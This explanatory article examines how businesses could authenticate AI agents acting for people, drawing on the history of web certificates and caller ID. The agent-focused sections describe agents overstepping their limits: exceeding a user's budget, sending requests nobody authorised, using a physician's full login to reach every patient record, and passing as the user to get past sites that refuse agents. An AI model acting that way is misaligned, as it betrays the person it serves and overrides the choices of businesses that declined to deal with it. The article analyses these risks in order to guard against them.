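# Authenticating AI agents that speak or act for people: lessons from caller ID and web certificates

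## What has to be proved when software acts for a person

An AI agent is software that does a job described in ordinary language by operating other programs. It opens websites, fills in forms, sends email, pays for things and, in some products, makes telephone calls. Companies now sell agents to the public as personal assistants. A business contacted by an agent has to decide whether to act on a request made for an absent person by software that another company runs. Authenticating the agent means giving the business evidence for that decision.

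Suppose Ana cannot keep her Tuesday clinic appointment and tells her AI assistant to move it to Thursday or Friday afternoon. The assistant changes the booking on the clinic's website, pays the 40-euro deposit for the new slot, and phones reception to confirm. The errand uses the web, a payment network and the telephone network, and nobody at the clinic deals with Ana herself.

Ana is invented, but products on sale, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, already do each part of her errand. According to Meta, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent between 8 September and 21 October 2026, and a quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Muse can also schedule appointments by telephone, though so far only for paying subscribers in the United States (Bell,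 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). OpenAI opened Dots, the agents inside ChatGPT, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, and to Europe at the same time (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

Some vocabulary helps from here on. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the assistant is the operator. The clinic is the relying party: it receives the request and must decide whether to trust it. Before it moves anything, the clinic may need to know:

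1. who operates the agent;
2. whether the agent acts for Ana, whose name is on the booking;
3. what Ana allowed it to do (move the appointment and pay 40 euros, say, but not open her test results);
4. whether that permission still holds;
5. whether this act, at this time and price, is what Ana wanted.

Other people have drawn up much the same list. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions need. In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026) of the consultancy Public Digital gives managers of public services a longer list. It also covers which particular agent is asking, and how the service can stop it, inspect what happened and put things right. Neither list includes what the person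 actually wanted, probably because a credential can record what Ana permitted but not what she had in mind.

Security engineers use "authentication" to mean establishing who or what is making a request, and "authorization" to mean establishing what the requester may do. Authentication covers the operator's name. Authorization covers Ana's connection to the agent, the extent of her permission, and whether that permission is still in force. Whether the act is what Ana wanted is a third matter that neither term covers.

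### Why one proof does not supply the next

Even if the clinic knows for certain which company operates the agent, it has learned very little about Ana. A company with millions of customers runs millions of agents, so it could operate both Ana's assistant and one belonging to a stranger who has found out her date of birth. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service learns "remarkably little" about whether to allow a request from knowing which software is making it. She wrote this after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. She also notes that "which software" is ambiguous, because a program is different from one running copy of it, and an agent may create a subagent to do part of the job.

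The telephone can add further uncertainty, because a human may place a call that a customer assigned to an AI agent. According to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), contractors placed some of the calls that people had asked Muse to make. A receptionist who took such a call could correctly conclude that she was speaking to a human and still mistake the contractor for the customer.

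Flanagan observes that a service can also establish that an agent may perform an action without learning who authorized it. The firm that processes Ana's 40 euros needs to know that the cardholder approved the sum, but it doesn't need her doctor's name. This matters for privacy because instructions to an agent reveal more than browsing does. In Flanagan's example, browsing shows that someone visited several airline websites, while their instructions to an agent show that they want a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Requiring every party to receive all five answers would expose such details to firms that don't need them.

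Every check can pass and the result can still be wrong. Suppose the assistant moves Ana's appointment to Thursday at three, but at the clinic's other branch, an hour away. The operator is genuine, the permission covers moving appointments, and Ana has not withdrawn it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that books a trip and exceeds the traveller's budget. If the budget was part of a permission that the seller, as the relying party, could read, the seller could have refused the sale. If the traveller only typed it into a chat with the agent, the seller had nothing to check. So the line between authority and wishes depends partly on how much of the wish somebody has put into a form that a stranger can test. Loosemore calls converting an instruction into enforceable limits the "genuinely new problem".

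Operators have begun to write such limits down, but mainly for their own use. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, or sends it to the user for approval, and users can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). That is useful to Ana but much less useful to the clinic, because blocking actions on the operator's side does not communicate the limits to the service at the other end, as South and colleagues had pointed out the year before. The clinic would have to trust that Sentinel, or something like it, was working.

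A recorded approval is the best evidence of Ana's wishes that a clinic is likely to get, but the more requests she tapped through that morning, the weaker that evidence is. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, so Muse asks for approval only before sensitive actions.

The clinic can still refuse. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon refused Muse access to its site and showed users a notice that "unauthorized AI" broke its conditions of use. Axios reported that the restaurant-booking service Resy had said it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Ana can give only her own permission, and the website's owner decides separately whether to allow the agent.

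### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most of the evidence that a machine can check depends on a pair of numbers: a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. A calculation with the private key produces a result that anyone can test with the public key. Nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public one if the keys are large enough.

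A digital signature uses both keys in the pair. Suppose the operator wants to sign the message "Move Ana's appointment to Thursday 15:00, deposit 40 euros".

- The operator's software first runs the text through a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called a digest. Changing a single character gives a completely different digest.
- It then combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the message.
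- The clinic's software computes the digest again from the message it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, allows a worked example with toy numbers. Let the public key be the pair 3233 and 17, the private key 2753, and the digest 2790. To sign, the operator raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder:

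2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

The signature is 65. To check it, the clinic raises 65 to the power 17, again keeps the remainder after dividing by 3233, and gets 2790, which matches the digest. If somebody changes 40 euros to 400 on the way, the check fails because the altered message has a different digest, while the signature still gives 2790. A forger would need 2753, and can find it only by splitting 3233 into its prime factors, 53 and 61. That takes seconds for a number this small, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

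A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The text may be false, and the signer may be a thief who copied the key. An incompetent agent can sign a booking at the wrong branch, and an agent can sign a request to move its principal's appointment without any instruction from her. The signature also doesn't show that the message is new. An eavesdropper could record it and send it again, so designers usually add the time or a number that the recipient will accept only once.

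The clinic also needs to know whose public key it has, because the key itself is only a number. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that others trust to issue such statements. The clinic's software would come with a list of CAs and their public keys. It would check the CA's signature on the operator's certificate, take the operator's key from the certificate, and use that key to check the message about Ana's appointment. Ana's browser already checks the clinic's certificate in the same way whenever she opens its website. That certificate ties a key to the site's domain name.

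The chain of checks must end somewhere, and here it ends at the list of certificate authorities (CAs) that the clinic's software trusts. If a CA on that list signs a certificate for an impostor, the signature is valid, so the software accepts the impostor.

### Tokens, and how permission ends

Certificates confirm names, but permission is usually granted through an access token, a credential that lets software use an account within set limits. Ana signs in to the clinic's website herself and agrees to let the assistant view and move her appointments. The clinic's server then issues the assistant a token for those two actions. The assistant attaches the token to each request and never learns her password. South and colleagues point out that people already grant access this way when they let an application read their calendar, commonly through a standard called OAuth, and that agents could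 use the same method with more carefully set limits. The most common kind of token works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a stolen one until it stops working.

A credential can stop being valid in two ways. It can expire on a date written into it, as the token for Ana's appointment might on Friday at six. Anyone who can read the date can apply it without asking anyone else. A credential can also be revoked, meaning cancelled before that date, which is harder. If Ana changes her mind on Wednesday, the token does not change and any signature on it still verifies, so whoever receives it has to find out about the cancellation from somewhere else.

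The clinic can easily check whether a token it issued has been cancelled, because it can consult its own records. When a CA, a bank or the operator issued the credential, the clinic has to learn of the cancellation from that organisation, and it needs a policy for when the issuer's server does not answer. If it refuses everyone, it turns away honest patients, but if it accepts everyone, an attacker who blocks the server's answer can keep using a credential that Ana has revoked. Short lifetimes reduce the damage, but credentials then need renewing more often, and more can go wrong.

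### Delegation and impersonation

So far the assistant has appeared at the clinic as itself. It could instead log in with Ana's username and password. This is called impersonation, a technical term that doesn't imply Ana is deceived. The agent acts with the principal's own credentials, so the clinic's log would read only "moved by Ana". In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity, with authority that the principal has visibly given it, and the log would read "moved by this assistant, for Ana".

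Consumer products already let software impersonate its user. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password. Meta keeps users' passwords in what Zuckerberg calls a "secure credential store", which he says Muse cannot read. That would protect the password from the agent, but the website would still receive an ordinary login for Ana's account. Similarly, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's Call for Me, which phones businesses for Pixel owners, calls from the user's own number. A clinic could correctly recognise Ana's number and still be wrong about who was talking.

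An agent that logs in with Ana's password can open everything Ana can open. South and colleagues imagine a physician who uses an agent to help with diagnoses in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with basic credentials, so the portal treats it as having a physician's full abilities and gives it access to every patient record, including a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording. The agent handles only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written data and adds a stock caveat, which the physician overlooks. Nobody acts maliciously, but the portal has no way to detect that a text-only program is using the account, so it doesn't request a human review of the video.

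Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. Some agents that run in a company's cloud sign their requests. Others work inside the customer's own browser or phone, and may send the service the same cookies, account identity and device signals that the customer would. For those cases he recommends controls on the action itself, such as capping spending, asking the person again, sending a receipt and providing a way to undo the result. The clinic, for example, might text Ana before giving the old slot to someone else.

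Delegation is better for nearly everyone involved, but impersonation is much more practical today because it works on any website with a login page, while delegation requires the clinic to have built a system that accepts it. Refusals like those of Amazon and Resy are a second reason not to disclose that an agent is acting, since an agent that identifies itself may be blocked where one that passes for its user may get through.

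### Why caller ID and web certificates are useful comparisons

Two older systems have tried to prove identity on the scale that personal agents are now reaching. Web certificates let a browser check that it has reached the site named in the address bar. Signed caller ID, based on the STIR/SHAKEN standards, lets telephone providers sign the caller's number so that the receiving provider can check it. Both deal mainly with who is acting, so a clinic whose site has a valid certificate may still be incompetent, and a caller with a signed number may not have Ana's permission.

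Caller ID and web certificates had to work under the same conditions that agents face. Both systems serve strangers. A browser has to judge sites its user has never visited, and a receptionist answers calls from people she has never met. Both also run across competing firms. A browser accepts certificates from many rival certificate authorities, and one telephone provider has to interpret another's signatures, so a careless firm can cause losses to people who never chose to deal with it.

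Website owners have often paid the CAs that certify them, and telephone providers sign calls for their own paying customers. A bad signature hurts the site's visitor or the person who answers the telephone, who is usually not the signer's customer. Ana's subscription would likewise go to the company that vouches for her assistant. Osmonbekov reported that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which would give an operator a second reason to want the other party to accept its assistant.

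## Certificates for websites and the break-ins of 2011

Before Ana's browser shows her the clinic's website, it checks whether the computer that answered belongs to the clinic's domain name. The method dates from the mid-1990s, when Netscape added encrypted connections to its browser so that people could shop online. Every address that begins with "https" still uses the same basic method.

The maker of the browser or of the operating system chooses the list of trusted CAs, and few users ever look at it. Each entry is called a root certificate. The theft of the private key that matches it would be a disaster, so a CA usually keeps that key offline and uses it only to sign certificates for intermediate keys. Those do the daily work of signing certificates for websites. The clinic's server therefore sends two certificates, one for the clinic and one for the intermediate that signed it. The browser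 then:

1. checks that the clinic's certificate names the address Ana asked for and has not expired;
2. verifies the signature on it with the intermediate's key;
3. verifies the signature on the intermediate's certificate with a root key from its own list;
4. makes the server sign something new, to prove that it has the private key that belongs to the clinic's certificate.

Without the last step an impostor could simply copy the clinic's certificate, which is public.

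Before a CA signs a certificate, it has to find out whether the applicant is entitled to the name. For most certificates it does only domain validation, which tests whether the applicant controls the domain but not whether the applicant is, for example, a clinic. The CA might email a code to an administrator's address at the domain, or ask the applicant to put a file with a random number on the site.

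### Any CA could vouch for any site

The clinic may have chosen a careful CA, but that would have given it little protection. In 2011 Ana's browser would have accepted a certificate for the clinic's address from any CA on its list, so an attacker could go to a careless one. Soghoian and Stamm pointed out in *Certified Lies* that the major browsers trusted hundreds of firms in this way. They worried mainly about governments, because a state could order a CA on its territory to issue a false certificate for any website in the world. The state's intelligence service could then intercept the site's traffic without causing a warning.

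Some arithmetic shows how quickly the risk builds up. Suppose the list has n CAs, and each has the same probability p of a break-in during a year, independently of the others. One CA gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one break-in is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 CAs and p = 0.5%, this is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The whole list would average one break-in every two years, even though each CA would average only one every 200 years.

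These figures are invented, and real CAs are not equally careful. If 99 of the firms instead cut their risk to 0.1% while the last one stayed at 20%, the chance of a break-in at one or more firms would be about 28%. Removing the careless firm from the list would reduce it to 9%.

### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo, a large CA, let partner firms check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. According to a post on Comodo's blog, quoted in The Green Sheet's *Comodo compromise draws swift response* (2011), an attacker obtained the user name and password of a partner in Southern Europe. On 15 March 2011 he used that account to create a new user and ordered nine certificates. They covered login or download pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as well as "global trustee", which isn't a web address.

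Comodo noticed almost at once and revoked all nine. In its *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), it said that its own signing keys were safe and that it knew of only one certificate that the attacker had definitely received. It also concluded that a state was probably responsible, because the connections came mainly from Iran and the attacker had gone after communications rather than banks. This evidence was circumstantial, since nobody can tell from an address in Tehran who ordered the attack.

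Comodo told Mozilla the next evening. Mozilla added the serial numbers of the false certificates to Firefox's code so that the browser would reject them, and released the new versions on 22 March. Until then it kept quiet because it feared that the attacker would block the updates. According to the University of Washington's *Detecting Certificate Authority Compromises and Web Browser Collusion* (2011), the public found out after the security researcher Jacob Appelbaum worked out what the unexplained revocations meant. Mozilla admitted in *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) that its silence had been "the wrong decision".

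Mozilla also explained in its post that browsers could not reject one partner's certificates and keep the rest, because Comodo had signed the nine certificates directly with a root key instead of using a separate intermediate for each partner. Rejecting everything from Comodo would have broken a significant part of the legitimate web. Comodo stayed on the lists, and Appelbaum (2011), in *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, suspected that the motive was partly commercial, because browser makers feared that users would switch to a rival that still "works".

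### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began as a venture of notaries in 1998. It was much smaller than Comodo, but browsers everywhere accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government relied on it for services such as vehicle and land registration. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar break-in, first for DigiNotar itself and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), is the fullest account.

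DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module designed to use them without releasing them, inside a room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN. On 17 June 2011 the intruder came in over the network by taking over two public web servers, at least one of which ran software with a known flaw. From there he reached the office network, and on 1 July the part of the network that held the CA servers. The CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, so he relayed his traffic through machines he already controlled and worked on the CA servers by remote desktop.

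The intruder could get certificates signed without stealing the keys, because the hardware module would sign whatever a CA server sent it as long as an employee had activated the right key with a smartcard. DigiNotar had almost no records of when its cards had been in use. According to log entries, however, several of its CAs were automatically publishing lists of revoked certificates, each of which needed a signature, so those CAs' keys must have been active. On 10 July the intruder issued his first false certificate, and by the end of that day he had 284.

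DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates issued with the office's records, and they didn't match. The company revoked the false certificates it could find, but the intruder issued another 124 the next day. DigiNotar called in an outside security firm. By the end of July it believed the trouble was over, and it made no public announcement.

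Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates for 53 names, among them Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Mossad. There may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were on servers he controlled.

One certificate that DigiNotar missed covered every address ending in google.com. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale against people in Iran. Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely fed false entries to the directory servers that translate names such as mail.google.com into numerical addresses. A browser opening Gmail would then connect to the attacker's machine, which presented DigiNotar's certificate, so the user saw nothing wrong. The attacker could collect the password, read the mail and use the mailbox to reset passwords on other services.

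The attack came to light because Chrome carried its own list of the CAs allowed to sign for Google's sites, and the Dutch firm DigiNotar was not on it. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, nearly six weeks after it had first detected the intruder. Chrome, like other browsers, would have accepted a false certificate for a site that had no such list. Google had no routine way to learn that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name, a gap that Certificate Transparency later addressed.

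On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and the browser makers that had not already done so soon followed. DigiNotar reported the break-in to the police on 5 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Its parent company, VASCO, had said at first that the break-in would have little material effect on the business, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recalled with some irony.

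Comodo survived a similar attack, apparently mainly because it could identify exactly which certificates were false, which DigiNotar could not do. DigiNotar's software may have allowed the intruder to make certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones, so nobody could safely rely on anything the affected CAs had signed. Comodo's size probably helped too, since removing it would have broken far more sites outside the Netherlands than removing DigiNotar did.

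The same person may have been behind both break-ins. Fox-IT found a script on one of DigiNotar's servers with a signature that investigators had also seen after the Comodo attack. If the same person did both, the arithmetic above is too simple in treating break-ins as independent, because an attacker who has learned how to break into one CA can try the next.

### Why revocation did not protect users

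Browsers could check whether a certificate was still good by sending its serial number to a server run by the CA, using an address contained in the certificate. While the false Google certificate was in use, DigiNotar's server received such requests from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran, and returned the response "good" 654,313 times.

The server followed the standard. It reported whether DigiNotar had revoked a certificate, and DigiNotar could not revoke one that it didn't know existed. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann had described this weakness in March, in the email discussion that Appelbaum started about the Comodo case. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server on 1 September to report every unknown serial number as revoked.

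Browsers might still have accepted a false certificate after it was discovered. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, tested this three days after the Comodo break-in and described the results on his blog, ImperialViolet, in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). He passed the browsers' traffic through a program that answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 opened the site with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 also opened it, but without the company name it normally showed. Chrome on Windows displayed a small mark that Langley expected most people to ignore.

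Browser makers were lenient because hotel and airport networks often block everything except the login page until the guest logs in, and that page may itself need a certificate check. But someone who can redirect a user's traffic to a false Gmail can usually block the revocation check too. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They were also slow, taking nearly a second on average, and they revealed to the CA which sites a person visited.

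Some people wanted browsers to refuse the connection whenever the revocation check failed. Firefox had a setting for this, and GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reported using it since it first appeared without a problem. That is decent evidence that a careful user could live with strict checking, but it doesn't answer Langley's objection that if everyone used it, a six-hour failure of a large CA's server would take down much of the secure web. He preferred certificates that lasted only a few days, so that a CA could end one by not renewing it. Three years later, in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he still advised users that turning on the checks made them no safer.

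Programs that connected to other programs did even less checking than browsers. Many websites let people sign in through an account held elsewhere, using a system called OpenID. The site's own software had to verify the login server's certificate, so updates to Firefox and Chrome didn't help. In a message quoted by Hanson (2011) in *SL comprimise*, John Bradley estimated that "something like 0%" of the sites he tested checked whether certificates had been revoked.

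### Company names in the address bar

Domain validation doesn't establish who owns a site, so in the late 2000s CAs and browser makers introduced a more expensive certificate, called extended validation (EV). The CA checked that the applicant was a legally registered company, and browsers showed the company's name beside the web address, usually in green. CAs and browser makers hoped that a PayPal customer would notice if "PayPal, Inc." was missing.

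In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll tested how far the company name in an EV certificate could be trusted. He registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the name of a well-known payment firm incorporated in Delaware, and bought an EV certificate for his company from Comodo. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll's account that he spent about $177 and less than an hour, and had the certificate 48 hours after forming the company. Apple's Safari made matters worse by showing the company name in place of the web address. Willison (2017) noted in *Extended Validation is Broken* that an attacker would no longer need a convincing address.

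Carroll had not lied to anyone to get his certificate. The rival CA DigiCert (2018) conceded that the rules allowed researchers to obtain such certificates, since two companies in different states may share a name. Comodo CA nevertheless revoked his certificate some months later. After he complained, Comodo CA (2018) called the revocation an error and apologised. Carroll obtained a replacement from GoDaddy. Helme, who had paid for the replacement, reports in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that GoDaddy revoked it within about a day.

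Carroll also found that false information could pass the checks. He asked Dun & Bradstreet, whose business directory CAs used to confirm most American EV applications, to change his company's listing to a street address in Ohio that did not exist. He reported in *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS* (2018) that it agreed within days.

All this would matter less if people ignored the company name. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that they did, but each had only a few dozen participants. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, had a much larger sample because they worked at Google and could experiment on Chrome. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the company name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the name,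 those who no longer saw it should have hesitated to fill in forms or enter card details.

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
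| Site information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People opened the panel more often when they could click on the name, but they hardly ever did anything in it, so some of those clicks may have been accidents. Thompson and colleagues also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, one site showed a drop in visits, from 18.6 to 14.3 per user, but this may have reflected ordinary differences in how much people browsed.

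The experiment was limited, as its designers acknowledged, because the sites were genuine and looked it, so users had no other reason for suspicion. A missing name might still have helped someone who already found the address odd. The experiment also could not detect subtler caution, such as typing a throwaway password.

To test the "Stripe, Inc" trick, the same team showed PayPal's login page to 592 people in the United States and HSBC's to 650 people in Britain. Some participants saw the wrong country code beside the company name, either Mexico's, Russia's or Brazil's. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people said they felt about logging in. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned it.

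People did little better with the web address itself. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a copy of Google's login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service. When asked which website it was, 85% said Google. The team tried seven ways of displaying the address, most meant to make the true domain stand out, and none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that people were confident they could identify a site from its address but were easily misled.

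Apple had already removed the company name from Safari on the iPhone in September 2018, when Hunt declared the product finished in *Extended validation certificates are dead*.

### Valid certificates on dishonest sites

Under their rules, EV certificates have never guaranteed that a site is honest. The current version, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), states that a certificate covers a company's identity, not its behaviour, and gives no assurance that the company obeys the law or is safe to do business with. A domain-validated certificate provides even less assurance because it confirms only that somebody controls a domain name.

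Criminals can meet that condition as easily as anyone else. A fraudster who registers an address that resembles PayPal's controls that address, so a CA that certifies it has made no mistake. The victim then gets an encrypted connection to the fraudster. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, made such certificates free and automatic. By 8 December 2016 it had issued 409 with "Paypal" in the site's name, and by mid-January 2017 it had issued 709, according to *Certified Malice* (2017).

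Helme argues that CAs should not refuse such applications, because a CA that judges content becomes a censor. His example is a site called paypal-class-action.com, which PayPal might want closed but which could be legitimate. Carroll's experience supports him, since two CAs took down a critic's site although he had broken no rule. Screening applications is also difficult in practice, because a CA sees only an application for a name, and the owner can put up a fraudulent page an hour after the certificate arrives.

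Many users still took the certificate as a sign of safety. In the HSBC survey, between 21% and 35% of the British participants who explained their answers said they felt comfortable because they saw the padlock or "https".

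## How browsers repaired the certificate system, 2012–2026

Browser makers could do little about fraudsters who obtained valid certificates for addresses they owned. They had a better chance against misissuance, in which a CA issues a certificate to someone who isn't entitled to it. Google had learned of DigiNotar's false certificate only by luck, and its engineers wanted a more dependable way to detect such certificates. In 2013 Adam Langley and two colleagues published the first standard for Certificate Transparency. CAs enter certificates in public, append-only logs, which domain owners can search for certificates they never ordered. In *RFC 9162*, a later version of the standard, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say they intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force CAs to log them all.

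### How a log proves what it contains

A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly delete an embarrassing entry. The designers therefore arranged the entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole log into one hash. Suppose a log holds eight certificates. Its software hashes each one, which gives h1 to h8, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left:

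```
                   root
              /            \
         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
      h12     h34        h56     h78
     /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined, h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34, and so on. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing one certificate would change every hash above it, including the root.

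If the clinic's certificate is number 3, the log can prove that it is in the tree by supplying just three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Whoever is checking then:

1. hashes the certificate to get h3;
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234;
4. combines h1234 with h5678, and compares the result with the signed root.

This is an inclusion proof. To fake one, the operator would have to find different hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows how to do that for a good hash function. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 2^30 certificates, a little over a billion, has 30 hashes and takes up less than a kilobyte.

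A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log held six certificates yesterday, so its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today it holds eight. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The checker hashes h1234 with h56, which should give yesterday's root. It then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and hashes h1234 with h5678, which should give today's root. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged.

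A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees and show each one to different people. Each tree would pass its own tests, but anyone who compared them would have two different signed roots for a log of the same size, which would prove the fraud.

### How logging became compulsory

Adding a certificate to the tree takes time, and website owners don't want to wait. The CA therefore sends each log a draft of the certificate, marked so that browsers will reject it. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and the browser checks their signatures.

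The browser usually checks only the log's promise to include the certificate. Asking the log for an inclusion proof would slow the connection and tell the log's operator which site Ana was visiting. The IETF's draft, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), lets anyone who has seen a timestamp demand proof of inclusion later. If the log cannot supply it, the timestamp is evidence that the log broke its promise.

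Many browsers require proof that a certificate has been submitted to at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). An attacker who controls a CA can therefore either log a false certificate, where the victim may see it, or try to corrupt two log operators as well. The logs do not prevent misissuance. To detect it, someone has to run a monitor, a program that reads new entries and sends an alert when an unexpected certificate appears.

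Google made logging compulsory in stages. From early 2015, Chrome showed the company name for an EV certificate only if the CA had logged it. Chrome then required logging for every certificate issued after April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, and Firefox in February 2025. CAs had little choice but to comply, because browsers would have shown warnings for unlogged certificates.

### Expelling a CA without breaking its customers' sites

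In 2011 browser makers kept Comodo partly because removing it would have broken too many sites. Google tried a gentler form of removal in 2015, after the Chinese CA CNNIC gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, an intermediate certificate that could sign for any site. MCS used it to make certificates for Google's domains. Google (2015) found no sign of abuse but said CNNIC had delegated its authority to "an organization that was not fit to hold it". Chrome removed CNNIC's root but still accepted a list of its existing certificates (Virus Bulletin, *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*, 2015).

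Symantec was a much harder case, because by Google's estimate it had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates in 2015. That September, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not ordered. Staff at Thawte, a Symantec brand, had made it as a test. Symantec at first reported 23 such test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec admitted to another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

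In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. The inquiry that followed showed that Symantec had let four partner firms check applicants without proper supervision. Google said this cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec insisted that only 127 were wrong. The companies could both have been honest, since poor records can leave a CA unable to show whether a certificate was properly checked.

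In April 2018, Chrome began rejecting certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October it began rejecting the rest. Symantec had by then sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, which issued replacements from its own systems. Some site owners did not replace their certificates despite more than a year's notice. Mozilla postponed rejecting the remaining certificates in Firefox because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used them.

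A cut-off date works only if certificates are dated reliably. Browser makers had agreed to reject certificates that used an outdated hash function, SHA-1, if a CA had issued them after January 2016. The Chinese CA WoSign backdated its certificates, according to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*, and browser makers stopped trusting it. Chrome now uses the log's timestamp, which the CA cannot choose. It accepts certificates logged before the cut-off until they expire and rejects later ones, a method that the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says should minimise disruption.

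Google used this method against Entrust in 2024. Entrust had issued about 26,000 EV certificates without a required link to its policies, kept issuing them for a time after it learned of the fault, and then missed the deadline for revoking them. The missing link put no user at risk, but browser makers were alarmed that Entrust chose which rules to follow after years of promising to improve. Chrome and Mozilla set cut-offs in November 2024. Cloudflare told its own customers that Entrust had arranged to supply Entrust customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com.

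Chrome stopped trusting the Taiwanese CA Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA Netlock for similar reasons. *Google Drops Trust in Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock Root Certificates* (Doyle, 2025) lists compliance failures, broken commitments and no measurable progress. Chrome stopped accepting certificates they issued after 31 July 2025, but older ones were unaffected, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*. Google's general test, given in *Sustaining digital certificate security* (2025), is whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it, so a CA can lose its place even if nobody has broken into it.

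### Free certificates and the spread of HTTPS

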